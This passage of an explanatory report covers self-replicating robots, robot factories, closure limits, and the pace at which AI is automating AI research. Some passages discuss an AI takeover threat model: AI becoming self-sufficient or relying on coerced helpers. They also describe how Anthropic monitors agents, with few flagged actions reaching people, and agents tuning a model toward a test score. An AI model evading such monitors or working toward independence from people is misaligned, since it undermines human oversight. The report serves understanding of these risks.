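Kriegman and colleagues also simulated swarms of xenobots that closed electrical circuits by bumping into loose wires, to find out how much useful work copying might yield. The number of lights the swarms switched on grew with the square of the time, even though the simulation kept supplying fresh cells. That is slower than the steady doubling people usually imagine when they worry about self-copying machines.

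### Inchworms that build inchworms

The MIT inchworms that Amira Abdel-Rahman works on are meant to put up large structures, and they would copy themselves to finish the job sooner. Suppose that one robot has to build a solid cube from small blocks, carrying one block at a time from a pickup point. Doubling the length of the cube's sides means eight times as many blocks and trips that are twice as long, so the job takes about sixteen times as long. If the number of robots doubles too, it takes about eight times as long. For a cube with sides 2ᴺ blocks long, the building time therefore grows in proportion to

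2⁴ᴺ with one robot, and 2³ᴺ with 2ᴺ robots

Building those 2ᴺ robots takes only about N rounds, because each new robot helps build the next ones. If the robots can also build bigger robots that carry bigger blocks, the time grows only as 2²ᴺ.

*Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation of robots that build other robots. The team had built a real inchworm robot and real modules, but the magnets joining the modules were too weak for one robot to build another. Given a limited stock of parts, the planning program looks for the mix of large and small robots that finishes a structure soonest, including the time spent building the robots. Another robot is worth making only if it saves more time than it takes to build.

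The first copy in hardware came in 2024. Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld, in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, replaced the magnets with solder joints that the robot can melt and reset. Each robot has eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. A person handed the modules one at a time to the first robot, which stacked them. The new robot heated its own joints, taking about six minutes per connection. When the stack grew too tall for the first robot to reach, the unfinished robot bent so that the first could add the last piece.

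A central computer planned the movements, and the robots carried them out without anyone steering them. The second robot then helped the first build a small beam, which was strong enough to hold one of the robots. Smith and colleagues did not report that the second robot built a third. They made the modules from servo motors, microcontrollers and circuit boards that anyone can buy, and the new robot got its power through a wire.

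Reliability would be a problem for a longer chain of copies. When Smith and colleagues walked a robot back and forth along a beam, it failed 7.1% of the time, mainly because it could not sense that a step had gone wrong. If every step carried that risk, a robot would complete twenty steps in a row only 23% of the time (0.929²⁰ ≈ 0.23).

### Robots that take parts from other robots

Lipson's group, by then at Columbia University, tried to make robots that grow by taking in loose modules or pieces of other robots. Under the two rules in *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), such a robot may get physical help only from robots made of the same components, and people may supply only energy and robot parts.

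Their modules are bars that stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres, with magnets at the ends and motors and batteries inside. Six bars can crawl together, join into a flat shape and fold up into a pyramid. The pyramid can then pick up a seventh bar and use it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a gentle downhill slope. It can also drop a bar whose battery has run out and pick up a replacement. A person controlled the bars from a keyboard in all the physical experiments. The operator needed 37 attempts to learn to fold the flat shape, with changes to the ramp and obstacles along the way.

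In the experiment closest to reproduction, a pyramid-shaped robot with a walking stick stood on a platform, reached down through a slot and lifted a flat group of six bars so that they could close into a new pyramid. This worked in three of the ten attempts that followed the last change to the set-up. The new robot was not an exact copy because it had no walking stick, the seventh bar it would need to lift others in the same way.

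Wyder and colleagues suggest that the bars could grow into robots even if they moved at random, but their simulation provides little support for this. In 2,000 twenty-minute runs with random commands, the bars often joined into flat shapes but never formed a pyramid. The researchers expect that more runs would eventually produce one. They may be right, but the chance in any one run is probably well under 1%.

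### Robotic budding

In October 2026 the same laboratory reported exact copies. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single module design, made of two hollow triangular pieces connected by two motorised joints. Each module contains two servo motors, a rechargeable battery and a small Arduino computer, with magnets at both ends so that any end can attach to any other. A module can lie flat or fold up. Three modules make a body the researchers call a trilobite, and five make a "seal" with rear flippers.

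To make a new seal, the experimenters scattered five spare modules near a finished seal, the parent. An operator watched and used a web browser to tell the parent, one command at a time, to step forward, turn left or turn right. When the parent's magnets touched a spare module, the two snapped together, and the operator judged by eye whether they had connected. Once the parent was dragging all five flat modules behind it, they folded into the shape of a second seal. The operator triggered a pre-programmed set of movements that pulled the two bodies apart, then steered the new seal through several turns to show that it could move independently.

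Zhang and colleagues write the process as

R(O) + E → R(O ∪ E) → R(O) + R(E)

O is the parent's original set of modules, E is the set of spare ones, and R means a connected robot made from a set. Every original module ends up back in the parent, and every spare one in the offspring, so the researchers compare the process to budding, in which a parent stays whole, rather than to a cell splitting in two.

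Zhang and colleagues completed the process once with each body, so they don't know how often it fails. They call the work a preliminary demonstration. The offspring is physically equipped to collect modules of its own, but nobody has tested whether it can produce another generation. The team is working on sensors to replace the operator, repeated trials and a second generation.

Unlike the cubes of 2005, which used modules waiting at fixed points, the budding robots can use modules scattered on the floor. But an operator has to bring the robot and the module together accurately, which the fixed points did for the cubes. None of these motor-driven robots has both found scattered modules and assembled a copy without a person in control.

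### Who makes the parts?

*Evolution of Things* (2011) distinguished self-assembly, which joins basic elements into a larger machine, from strict self-replication, which also reproduces the basic elements. Robots could already copy a structure if they had a reserve of modules, but replicating the modules themselves was "so far unsolved, even in principle". "Even in principle" is probably too strong, because living cells make their own components, which shows that physics allows it. Von Neumann's proof doesn't show how a machine could do this, though, because his machine took its parts from a stockroom. Fifteen years later, the budding robots still depend on modules that people build around bought motors, batteries and chips.

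A replicator that depends on ready-made parts can still be dangerous if the parts are plentiful. A virus can't make its own proteins, but it spreads because it is surrounded by cells that can. Robots that take parts from other robots could become a concern if there were millions of compatible modules. At present, such modules exist in small numbers in the laboratories that made them, and those from different laboratories don't fit together, since MIT's join with solder and Columbia's with magnets.

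Even if the robots learned to bud without an operator, Lipson's point about the supply of parts would still apply. Each new seal uses ten servo motors, five batteries and five small computers. If the number of seals doubled each generation, one seal would become 1,024 after ten generations, and people or other machines would have had to make 10,230 motors for the new ones.

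## Can factories of robots make more robots without people?

No factory yet makes robots entirely without people. In September 2026, the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant that it advertises as robots building robots. UBTECH's robots there mainly move boxes and parts, while other machines and human workers assemble the new robots from components made by outside suppliers. A factory could still more realistically copy itself than a lone robot could, because it can combine hundreds of specialised machines, and a group of factories could in principle make one another's motors, chips and tools. How far robots could multiply this way depends on how much work people would still have to do and how many parts they would still have to supply.

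### The plant in Liuzhou

The plant, in the southern Chinese city of Liuzhou, started production on 12 September. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), it covers 14,000 square metres and has a planned capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year, one every ten minutes. It mainly makes the two-legged Walker S and the wheeled Cruzr.

The capacity of 10,000 robots a year and the pace of one every ten minutes are design targets, as Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* points out. At that pace, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one eight-hour shift every working day of the year. A line running day and night at the same pace would produce more than 52,000 a year. Building each robot takes longer than ten minutes, which is the interval between finished robots while others are at earlier stages of assembly, according to the Latvian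 news site MixNews. Each finished robot goes through more than four hours of tests, so at full speed the plant would have at least 24 robots under test at once.

Cruzr robots work there alongside human operators, lifting boxes off pallets and stacking them, loading the production line and carrying materials. For final assembly, Gasgoo lists collaborative arms (robot arms designed to share a workspace with people), lifting devices, driverless carts and rotating workbenches. According to Sözcü, specialised machines and human workers still do much of the precision assembly. A finished robot contains more than 2,000 screws, so building one every ten minutes would mean driving more than three screws a second. Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người* describes collaborative arms that help workers tighten them.

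MixNews notes that UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do, so "robots building robots" could describe a plant where they do 5% of the work or one where they do 60%. In October, a guide at UBTECH's showroom put the efficiency of the two-legged Walker S2 at about 30–40% of a person's and expected near parity in three to five years, as 최 reported in *화웨이 잠시 비켜! 선전의 새 간판기업 유비테크*. A robot that works three shifts a day at 35% of a person's pace gets about as much done as a person does in one shift, so it may still be worth buying for the tasks it can do.

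Customers also limit how many robots the plant makes, because it will stop making them if people stop buying them. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, about twenty times as many as a year earlier, but the plant's planned capacity is still more than five times that rate of sales. In *Chinese robot upstart sets goal of selling at least 10,000 humanoid robots*, Global Times reported that a new UBTECH joint venture hopes to sell 10,000 by 2030, about one year of the plant's planned output.

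Robots have helped to make robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc had announced a plant near Lake Yamanaka in which robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention". The company planned to start with 100 supervisors and, within five years, to produce $300 million worth of goods a year with 200 people, less than a tenth of the workforce an ordinary machine factory would need for the same output. Freitas and Zachary expected such plants to make robots cheaper, which would make it worthwhile to use them for more jobs, including making robots. This feedback can speed up growth even while people run every factory, but it could not continue without them.

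### What a self-copying factory would have to supply

Closure measures how far a machine and its copies can supply their own needs. The classic use of the idea is in a 1980 NASA summer study of a factory on the Moon, which Freitas and Gilbreath published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). Sending people to the Moon to rebuild worn-out equipment would be expensive and dangerous, so the study team proposed a factory that could build its own replacement.

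The design starts with a "seed" of 100 tons. Mining robots dig up lunar soil, and a chemical plant separates it into useful elements. Other machines turn these into metal parts, glass and electronics, and assembly robots build the parts into more factory. A roof of solar cells supplies the power. The team assumed that the seed could make 100 tons of its own components in a year. In the simplest case, where it takes a year to set up and every seed then builds one more each year, the number of seeds N after T years follows from

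T = 1 + log₂N

After ten years there would be 512 seeds. Freitas and Zachary calculated that if all the machines worked together on the next seed instead of each building its own, the factory could reach about a million tons a year in that time. After eighteen years it would make more than four billion tons a year, about as much as all human industry produced annually at the time. They called the numbers behind the design crude estimates, and NASA has never built the factory.

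These growth rates require complete closure, which Freitas and Zachary divide into three requirements. The factory must make and assemble all its own parts, generate enough energy, and control every step itself. A factory can meet some of these requirements but not others. If people on Earth steered the lunar robots, the factory would copy its hardware but depend on people to control it, as the budding robots at Columbia do when an operator steers them to each module.

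Making all the parts is hard because every new machine brings new parts with it. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and it needs extra machines to make them. If those machines introduce half a new kind of part for each kind they make, the next round of machines introduces half as many again, and so on. The total is

1,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2,000 kinds

If each kind of part requires an average of 0.9 new kinds, the total is 10,000. If it requires one or more, the list of parts never ends, and the factory can't achieve closure at any size. The factory can keep the average below one by using the same screw, motor or alloy in many machines. The list ends in the world economy, where people and machines together already make all the machines that make other machines. But Freitas and Zachary did not know how small a self-sufficient economy of machines could be.

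Raw materials raise a similar problem, which the NASA team worked out one element at a time. For each element, they calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process to make one kilogram of product:

R = O / (E × I)

Supplying an element for 1 kg of product takes O/(E × I) kg of soil, where O is the element's share of the finished product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team took to be 0.93. A machine that is half iron and 1% copper would need about 4 kg of soil from the Moon's dark plains to supply the iron for each kilogram of machine, because iron makes up 13.2% of that soil. It would need about 750 kg to supply the copper, which makes up 14.4 parts per million.

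The team found the same pattern in its real designs. A factory that used only 18 elements could supply all its own materials from 45 kg of soil per kilogram of product, whereas one that used the mix of 84 elements in American industry would need almost 3,000 kg. Either factory could reach 90% closure with 2 to 14 kg. The last few per cent required ten to a thousand times as much soil as everything before them. The team therefore suggested that it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and import the rest from Earth as "vitamins". Freitas and Zachary's examples include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

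A factory on Earth has even less reason to reach complete closure, because it can order the parts it can't make from a supplier. The Liuzhou plant is far from even 90% closure. China's manufacturing network can supply its batteries, motors, gearboxes, bearings and sensors, according to Sözcü, and a UBTECH vice president, Pang Jianxin, calls mass production inseparable from that network, as Antena 3 reports in *„Roboți care construiesc roboți”*. UBTECH's robots contribute only some of the labour, which is one of several things a self-copying factory would have to supply. Companies will probably automate more of the parts and labour as that becomes profitable, but they can make money without complete closure, and achieving it would cost extra.

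### Why 99% closure still leaves a ceiling

An invented example shows how incomplete closure limits growth. Suppose that outside suppliers can provide enough bought-in parts for 1,000 whole robots a year, and that robots make a share c of each of their successors. Each new robot then uses only 1 − c of a full set of bought-in parts, so the most robots they can build in a year is

1,000 / (1 − c)

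If 1,000 robots could each build one more robot a year, and the new robots could do the same, their number would double every year until parts ran short.

| Share of each robot that robots make | Most robots they can build in a year | First year in which parts run short |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 2 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 5 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 8 |
| 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 11 |
| 100% | No limit from bought-in parts | Never |

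Cutting the bought-in share by a factor of ten makes the ceiling ten times as high, but it allows only about three more years of doubling. Once the robots reach the ceiling, their number grows by the same amount each year instead of doubling, and it stops growing when old robots wear out as fast as new ones are built. If robots last ten years, there can never be more than 100,000 of them at 90% closure.

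The ceiling is less secure than it appears in the table, because the real supply of parts is not fixed. If the robots earned money for somebody, suppliers would build more factories to sell them parts. A stockpile also supports more robots as closure rises. Parts for 1,000 whole robots would be enough for 100,000 robots if robots made 99% of each successor themselves. Robots with near-complete closure therefore depend on people much less than a small laboratory robot does, because a modest theft or a willing supplier could support a large increase in their number.

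The percentage can also mislead if engineers measure it by weight. A robot's computer chips may weigh a few grams, so robots could make 99% of each successor and still depend completely on outside chip plants. The number of robots they can build is limited by whichever essential part is in shortest supply.

### Robot factories that build robot factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if AI and robots removed the need for human labour. Robot factories would build more and better robot factories, which would build still more. Even then, a single robot probably couldn't copy itself. Many factories would make parts for one another's machines, and together they would make everything the group is made of.

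Forethought expects three stages. In the first, AI would direct human workers through phones and cameras, and reorganise whole firms. This might raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better work by each person, threefold from better management, and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. This gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. In the second, robots would replace the human workers, and output could keep doubling. In the third, very small machines would take over production, because smaller things are quicker to build.

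Forethought expects robots to multiply more slowly than software improves. Rapid growth in robots would start later, because there is far more recorded data on office work than on physical work, and software avoids the practical difficulties of the physical world. The growth would also be slower. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while Forethought guesses that robot technology takes one to four years to double. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can immediately run millions of copies, but building millions of robots would take years, even with a perfect design. Complex factories also take longer to build than AI systems take to train.

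The most uncertain part of the argument is how fast the robots would double. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimated how fast fully automated factories could double by dividing the value of a factory's equipment by the value it adds in a year. For American manufacturing in 2022, the equipment was worth about 2.1 times the annual value added, so factories that made only more factories would take about two years to double. Forethought thinks AI management could make the doubling two to four times as fast.

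Its other estimate starts from the price of a robot. Suppose a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and does manual work as well as a person, and an American manual worker earns $40,000 a year. If the robot works day and night and is twice as productive per hour, it does $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to buy another robot in five months. Forethought lengthened this to a year or two because new robots would need new factories, which take one to two years to build. It then shortened the estimate because AI would replace expensive engineers. The main text gives a doubling time of about a year, and the appendix gives a few years.

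Going from 100,000 humanoid robots to a billion takes about thirteen doublings, which would take thirteen years at one year each and about eighty years at the recent rate of six years each. Forethought probably underestimates how long the first few doublings would take. Its first estimate counts only manufacturers' equipment, but the mines and power stations that supply them would also have to double, and these need a lot of equipment for each dollar they earn. Forethought also argues that doubling times would shorten once growth is under way, because costs fall with experience. It expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles.

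All these figures apply only if production needs no human labour. If any task still needs people, the supply of workers limits production, just as bought-in parts do. If people still do 1% of the labour in each robot, building a hundred times as many robots takes as much human labour as building today's number entirely by hand. Much therefore depends on when production stops needing people altogether.

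### When could AI do without people?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee argue about when AI might become what Cotra calls self-sufficient. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, and Lee is a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. If every person died of a plague, self-sufficient AI systems could run and repair the power plants, mines, chip factories and robots they depend on, and go on increasing their own numbers. Cotra thinks this milestone matters because AI systems that tried to wipe out humanity would need to survive without people.

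Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about why humanoid robots are not very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them, as she believes it was with self-driving cars. AI is improving quickly, and companies have begun to train robots by imitation and by trial and error. If she is right, better AI would make thousands of existing robots more useful at once. Lee thinks the bodies are also a problem, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. He says this is harder for a robot than dancing, because dancing is mostly a matter of physics.

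Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels. If so, they couldn't learn the skill from data, however good the AI. A common reply is that different sensors can make up for this, as laser scanners help self-driving cars whose cameras are worse than human eyes. The experiments with coding agents fit both views. ENPIRE's arms learned to insert pins reliably with ordinary hardware, which supports Cotra, but only at benches that people had designed around that one task.

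Lee's strongest argument is probably about durability. A robot that runs for an hour or two on a battery and breaks after a few days can't replace a human body that works for thirty years. If an elbow motor wears out every week, the robots may spend most of their effort repairing one another, using up parts and labour that would otherwise go into new robots. Lee's favourite example is Starship, whose wheeled delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere when he saw them in Virginia. Six years later the company was much bigger but its robots still weren't everywhere, although he doesn't think they needed any major hardware breakthrough.

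Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a prototype robot with a person's abilities to between a hundred million and a billion affordable robots. This isn't much slower than Forethought's scenario. He expects self-sufficiency much later than Forethought does mainly because he doesn't think the prototype is close.

Lee argues that chip factories depend on knowledge nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on those tasks by then because it is profitable, and that AI may become so good at learning that it can study the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve through trial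 and error.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how strong the profit motive is. Cotra expects demand for AI chips to exceed what the Taiwanese company TSMC can produce, so anyone who could automate chip factories and build more of them would earn a fortune. Lee suspects that the routine work in those factories is already automated, and that the remaining people fix what goes wrong, which is harder to automate. Lee is probably closer to right about timing, because factories would still need people after automating the routine work. But Cotra is probably right about the direction, because the shortage of experts gives companies a strong reason to try to automate the rest.

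Collier asked about all the work further up the supply chain, such as mining and transporting ore, where no single task is worth much money. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could do it. AI learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time by training on a broad range of text, and she expects physical skills to follow a similar pattern. Lee expects companies to keep using specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because this is cheaper than a humanoid that can do all of it. If a mine in Chile needs someone on site for the 1% that its machines can't do, a worker in another country can't do that work.

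Cotra and Lee therefore differ on how many people an AI economy would need before it became self-sufficient. Both expect a stage, well before that point, when AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people could then support millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more people, possibly tens of millions, because the tasks left to them are scattered around the world.

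Lee imagines specialised machines doing the assembly while a person brings them parts. The Liuzhou plant relies on both specialised machines and people for assembly, but UBTECH has its own robots bring the parts. People may therefore keep doing awkward repairs and fine assembly longer than fetching and carrying.

Cotra also allows for a route without humanoids, in which superintelligent AI in a data centre directs laboratory research that leads to tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably work something out, but he thinks it could take decades, just as engineers who can build airliners still can't build a bird that lands on a branch. Progress in robot factories can't settle this disagreement, which is about how fast intelligence alone can produce new technology.

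### What they would watch for

Lee treats humanoid robots as the main warning sign. He would forecast an earlier date if they quickly became more numerous, cheaper and more reliable, even if their hands stayed clumsy, since people could fit machines with bigger knobs. If other kinds of robot advanced while humanoids stayed rare, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra would also track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids made each year, and whether general-purpose robot software keeps improving. She would count automation by any kind of machine, not only humanoids.

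Robot production is rising fast. According to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree shipped about 8,400 and 5,900 humanoids in the first half of 2026. China expects to make more than 100,000 during the year. PrimeBOT went from its 5,000th robot to its 10,000th in only two weeks.

However, the totals depend on what counts as a humanoid. By one firm's count, AgiBot's 8,400 were 44% of the world market, which implies a total of about 19,000. UBTECH alone reported selling 16,123 humanoids in the same six months. Adding AgiBot's and Unitree's sales to that would exceed 19,000, so the two counts must use different definitions. Only 921 of UBTECH's were full-size. PrimeBOT's cost about $3,000 and are for homes, shops and schools. A boom in small companions shows that factories can make many motors and joints cheaply,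 but it is little evidence that robots can do a factory worker's job for years without breaking down. Lee's criteria of cost and repairability are therefore better tests than the number of robots.

Cotra would most like someone to map the whole process of making and running AI, from mines to power stations to chip factories, and count how many people it still needs. She guesses the number is now tens of millions. She thinks the difference between a million people and a thousand matters greatly for the risk of an AI takeover, because if only thousands or hundreds were needed, AI systems might manage with a small group who were coerced or chose to help.

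## How close is AI to building new AI systems on its own?

AI can't yet build a new AI model entirely on its own, but it already does much of the work. Anthropic estimated that by August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, under human supervision. At Amazon, coding agents worked without help for several weeks to take a large model through a late stage of its training. People still chose the goals, built the tests, and supplied the chips and electricity. The pace matters for robots because models of the same kind now write the software that controls them, so a better model could make robots more capable even without better hardware.

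### From an idea to a released model

Unlike copying an existing model, making a better one takes many steps. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, divides the part of this work done inside an AI company into more than sixty tasks. The title refers to O\*NET, an American database that breaks ordinary jobs into tasks. Epoch AI also rates how far AI has automated each task, on a scale that it admits is subjective.

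| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
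| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Building an AI system starts with deciding what to try. People still set the overall direction, but AI is getting better at the smaller choices within a project. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a good next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

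AI has gone furthest in writing code and running experiments. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic put into use, and human review had become a bottleneck. Scribner reported an OpenAI employee's statement that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models. People there decide which experiments to run, and AI systems run them and correct much of the work. Models can also reproduce the results of published papers when given the code and data. Anthropic points to CORE-Bench, a test of this skill, on which models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later.

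Agents can also prepare training data by generating artificial examples, filtering them and changing how much of each kind is used. They depend on people for data that doesn't exist yet, such as recordings of skilled manual work.

AI contributes least to obtaining chips and power. People built the chip factories, data centres and power stations, and companies compete for their output. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* noted in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Once the chips are running, agents can help monitor a training run and keep the machines working, two tasks on Epoch AI's list.

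Before a release, AI systems run and mark many of the tests, while people decide what the results mean and whether to go ahead. After the release, somebody has to keep the service stable and fix what breaks. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AI working at level 5 would notice such a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use with no person involved. Anthropic found no part of its research and development where Claude worked that way.

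### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic published the figure in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, using Epoch AI's scale but its own list of tasks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the procedure. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude model read the findings and assigned a level from 0 to 5.

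By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at the "collaborates" level or higher, and none was autonomous.

Claude therefore helped to grade its own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method across companies. The written records could also skew the result, because agents log everything they do, while two researchers who settle a question over lunch may leave no record. The grader therefore probably sees more of the AI's contribution than of the people's.

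The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may overstate how suddenly AI improved. A task moves from level 3 to level 4 roughly when AI goes from doing large chunks of it to doing most of it. If many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement could have pushed them all over it. The rise is still evidence of real progress, but it would be unwise to assume it will continue at the same pace to 100%.

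Work done "under human supervision" also includes a good deal that no person reviews. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. Other software read the logs afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for a further automatic check. About 50 of those reached a person. Staff also look at the results of the agents they direct, but they could have read only a small part of what 30,000 agents did.

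### Agents that tuned a model for weeks

A language model first learns to predict text. Then, in post-training, researchers adjust its weights further so that it follows instructions or reasons better. A team may spend weeks trying different mixtures of examples and training settings. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) gave this job to coding agents at Amazon. The agents worked on a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron model with 30 billion weights, aiming for a high score in an NVIDIA competition built around logic puzzles.

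Shi and colleagues set up a workspace with the starting model and working code for preparing data, training and testing. In each of four rounds, eight identical agents each took a fresh copy of the workspace. One kept the starting recipe, to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change. They edited the recipe and the data, launched training runs, fixed failures and wrote up their results. Another agent summarised the round, and a "meta agent" used the summary to rewrite the search instructions for the next round. The agents could not alter the original workspace or the overriding rules of the search.

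| Round | Score on the system's own test | Score on the public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start (recipe written by people) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The agents started with a recipe developed by people that already scored 0.80, and they raised the score to 0.86. Their entry ranked eighth out of roughly 4,000, and the best human entry scored 0.87.

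In round 3, the agents found that giving the model more practice on equation puzzles, its weakest area, raised its score on their internal test to record highs but barely changed its leaderboard score. When another agent gave those puzzles less weight, the model's score on them fell but its leaderboard score did not. The meta agent concluded that the internal test was no longer a good guide, and told the agents in the next round to look for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score. Wang's kitchen robot had no such outside score, and a person had to find the fault in its evaluator.

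Shi and colleagues reasonably treat this reversal as a discovery by the system, although their rules had told the meta agent to trust the leaderboard over the internal test. The system consulted that leaderboard in every round, so its final score partly reflects tuning to the leaderboard. The researchers also ran the campaign only once, and the gain from 0.85 to 0.86 could be chance. They have since run the system on models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but without a human result for comparison.

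The agents did research to improve Nemotron, but the improved Nemotron did not run the next round, so the process did not make the agents themselves any better. Shi and colleagues say that a system worth calling recursively self-improving should eventually manage the whole post-training of a leading model. They count their result as one instance of meeting that standard, but consider self-improvement far from solved.

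Agents do less well when compared with a company's own post-training. *TrainExplorer* (2026) had general coding agents post-train a small model with 4 billion weights. Across seven tests, the original model averaged 4.5% and the version its makers had post-trained and released averaged 44.8%. The best general agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 36.5%, about four-fifths of the official version's gain. It beat the official version at calling software functions, 93.5% to 84%, but scored 13.6% against 49.2% on a test of open-ended requests. This fits the other evidence that agents do best when a program can check the answer. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

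### Choosing the next experiment

An AI that writes perfect code must still choose which experiments are worth running. Researchers call this skill taste, which includes picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured experiment design and interpretation on eight AI research problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn wrote themselves so that no solutions existed online. The problems included choosing data for a model's first training and making models resist malicious prompts.

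The model under test could only describe experiments in words. A fixed coding agent turned each description into code, ran it on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and reported the results, so a model could not score well just by being a good programmer. Each attempt had 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each problem with the same budget and the same coding agent, and the best attempt set the standard. The score is a ratio:

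M = (chip time the expert needed) / (chip time the model needed)

Both times are for reaching the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, M is 2, and the model's judgment sped up the work as much as a chip running twice as fast would have.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The best score doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

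Models have improved faster at reaching a good result early than at reaching a better final result. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored chip time and compared only the scores at the end of the 40 hours, the models' results doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature to see whether the ideas were original. It found adjustments and combinations of known methods, and some modified ones, but no genuinely new components. The experts' submissions had no new components either. Of these, 20% adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part, so the result is weak evidence that AI only rearranges what people have discovered. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for people or AI to invent much.

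The strongest experts were better at telling whether an improvement was real. They first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

Researchers at leading companies also rarely have a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the ratio for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison favors the experts, who had known how their work would be scored. But the result suggests that a model that beats experts on a well-defined problem may lose to them on a vague one. Epoch AI got a similar result in November 2026, when it gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office. None met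 the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Is AI speeding up the work?

AI could do a large share of the tasks without speeding up a company's progress much, if the remaining tasks took most of the time. METR, the organisation where Cotra works, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, with access to staff, data on computing use, and results from unreleased models. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

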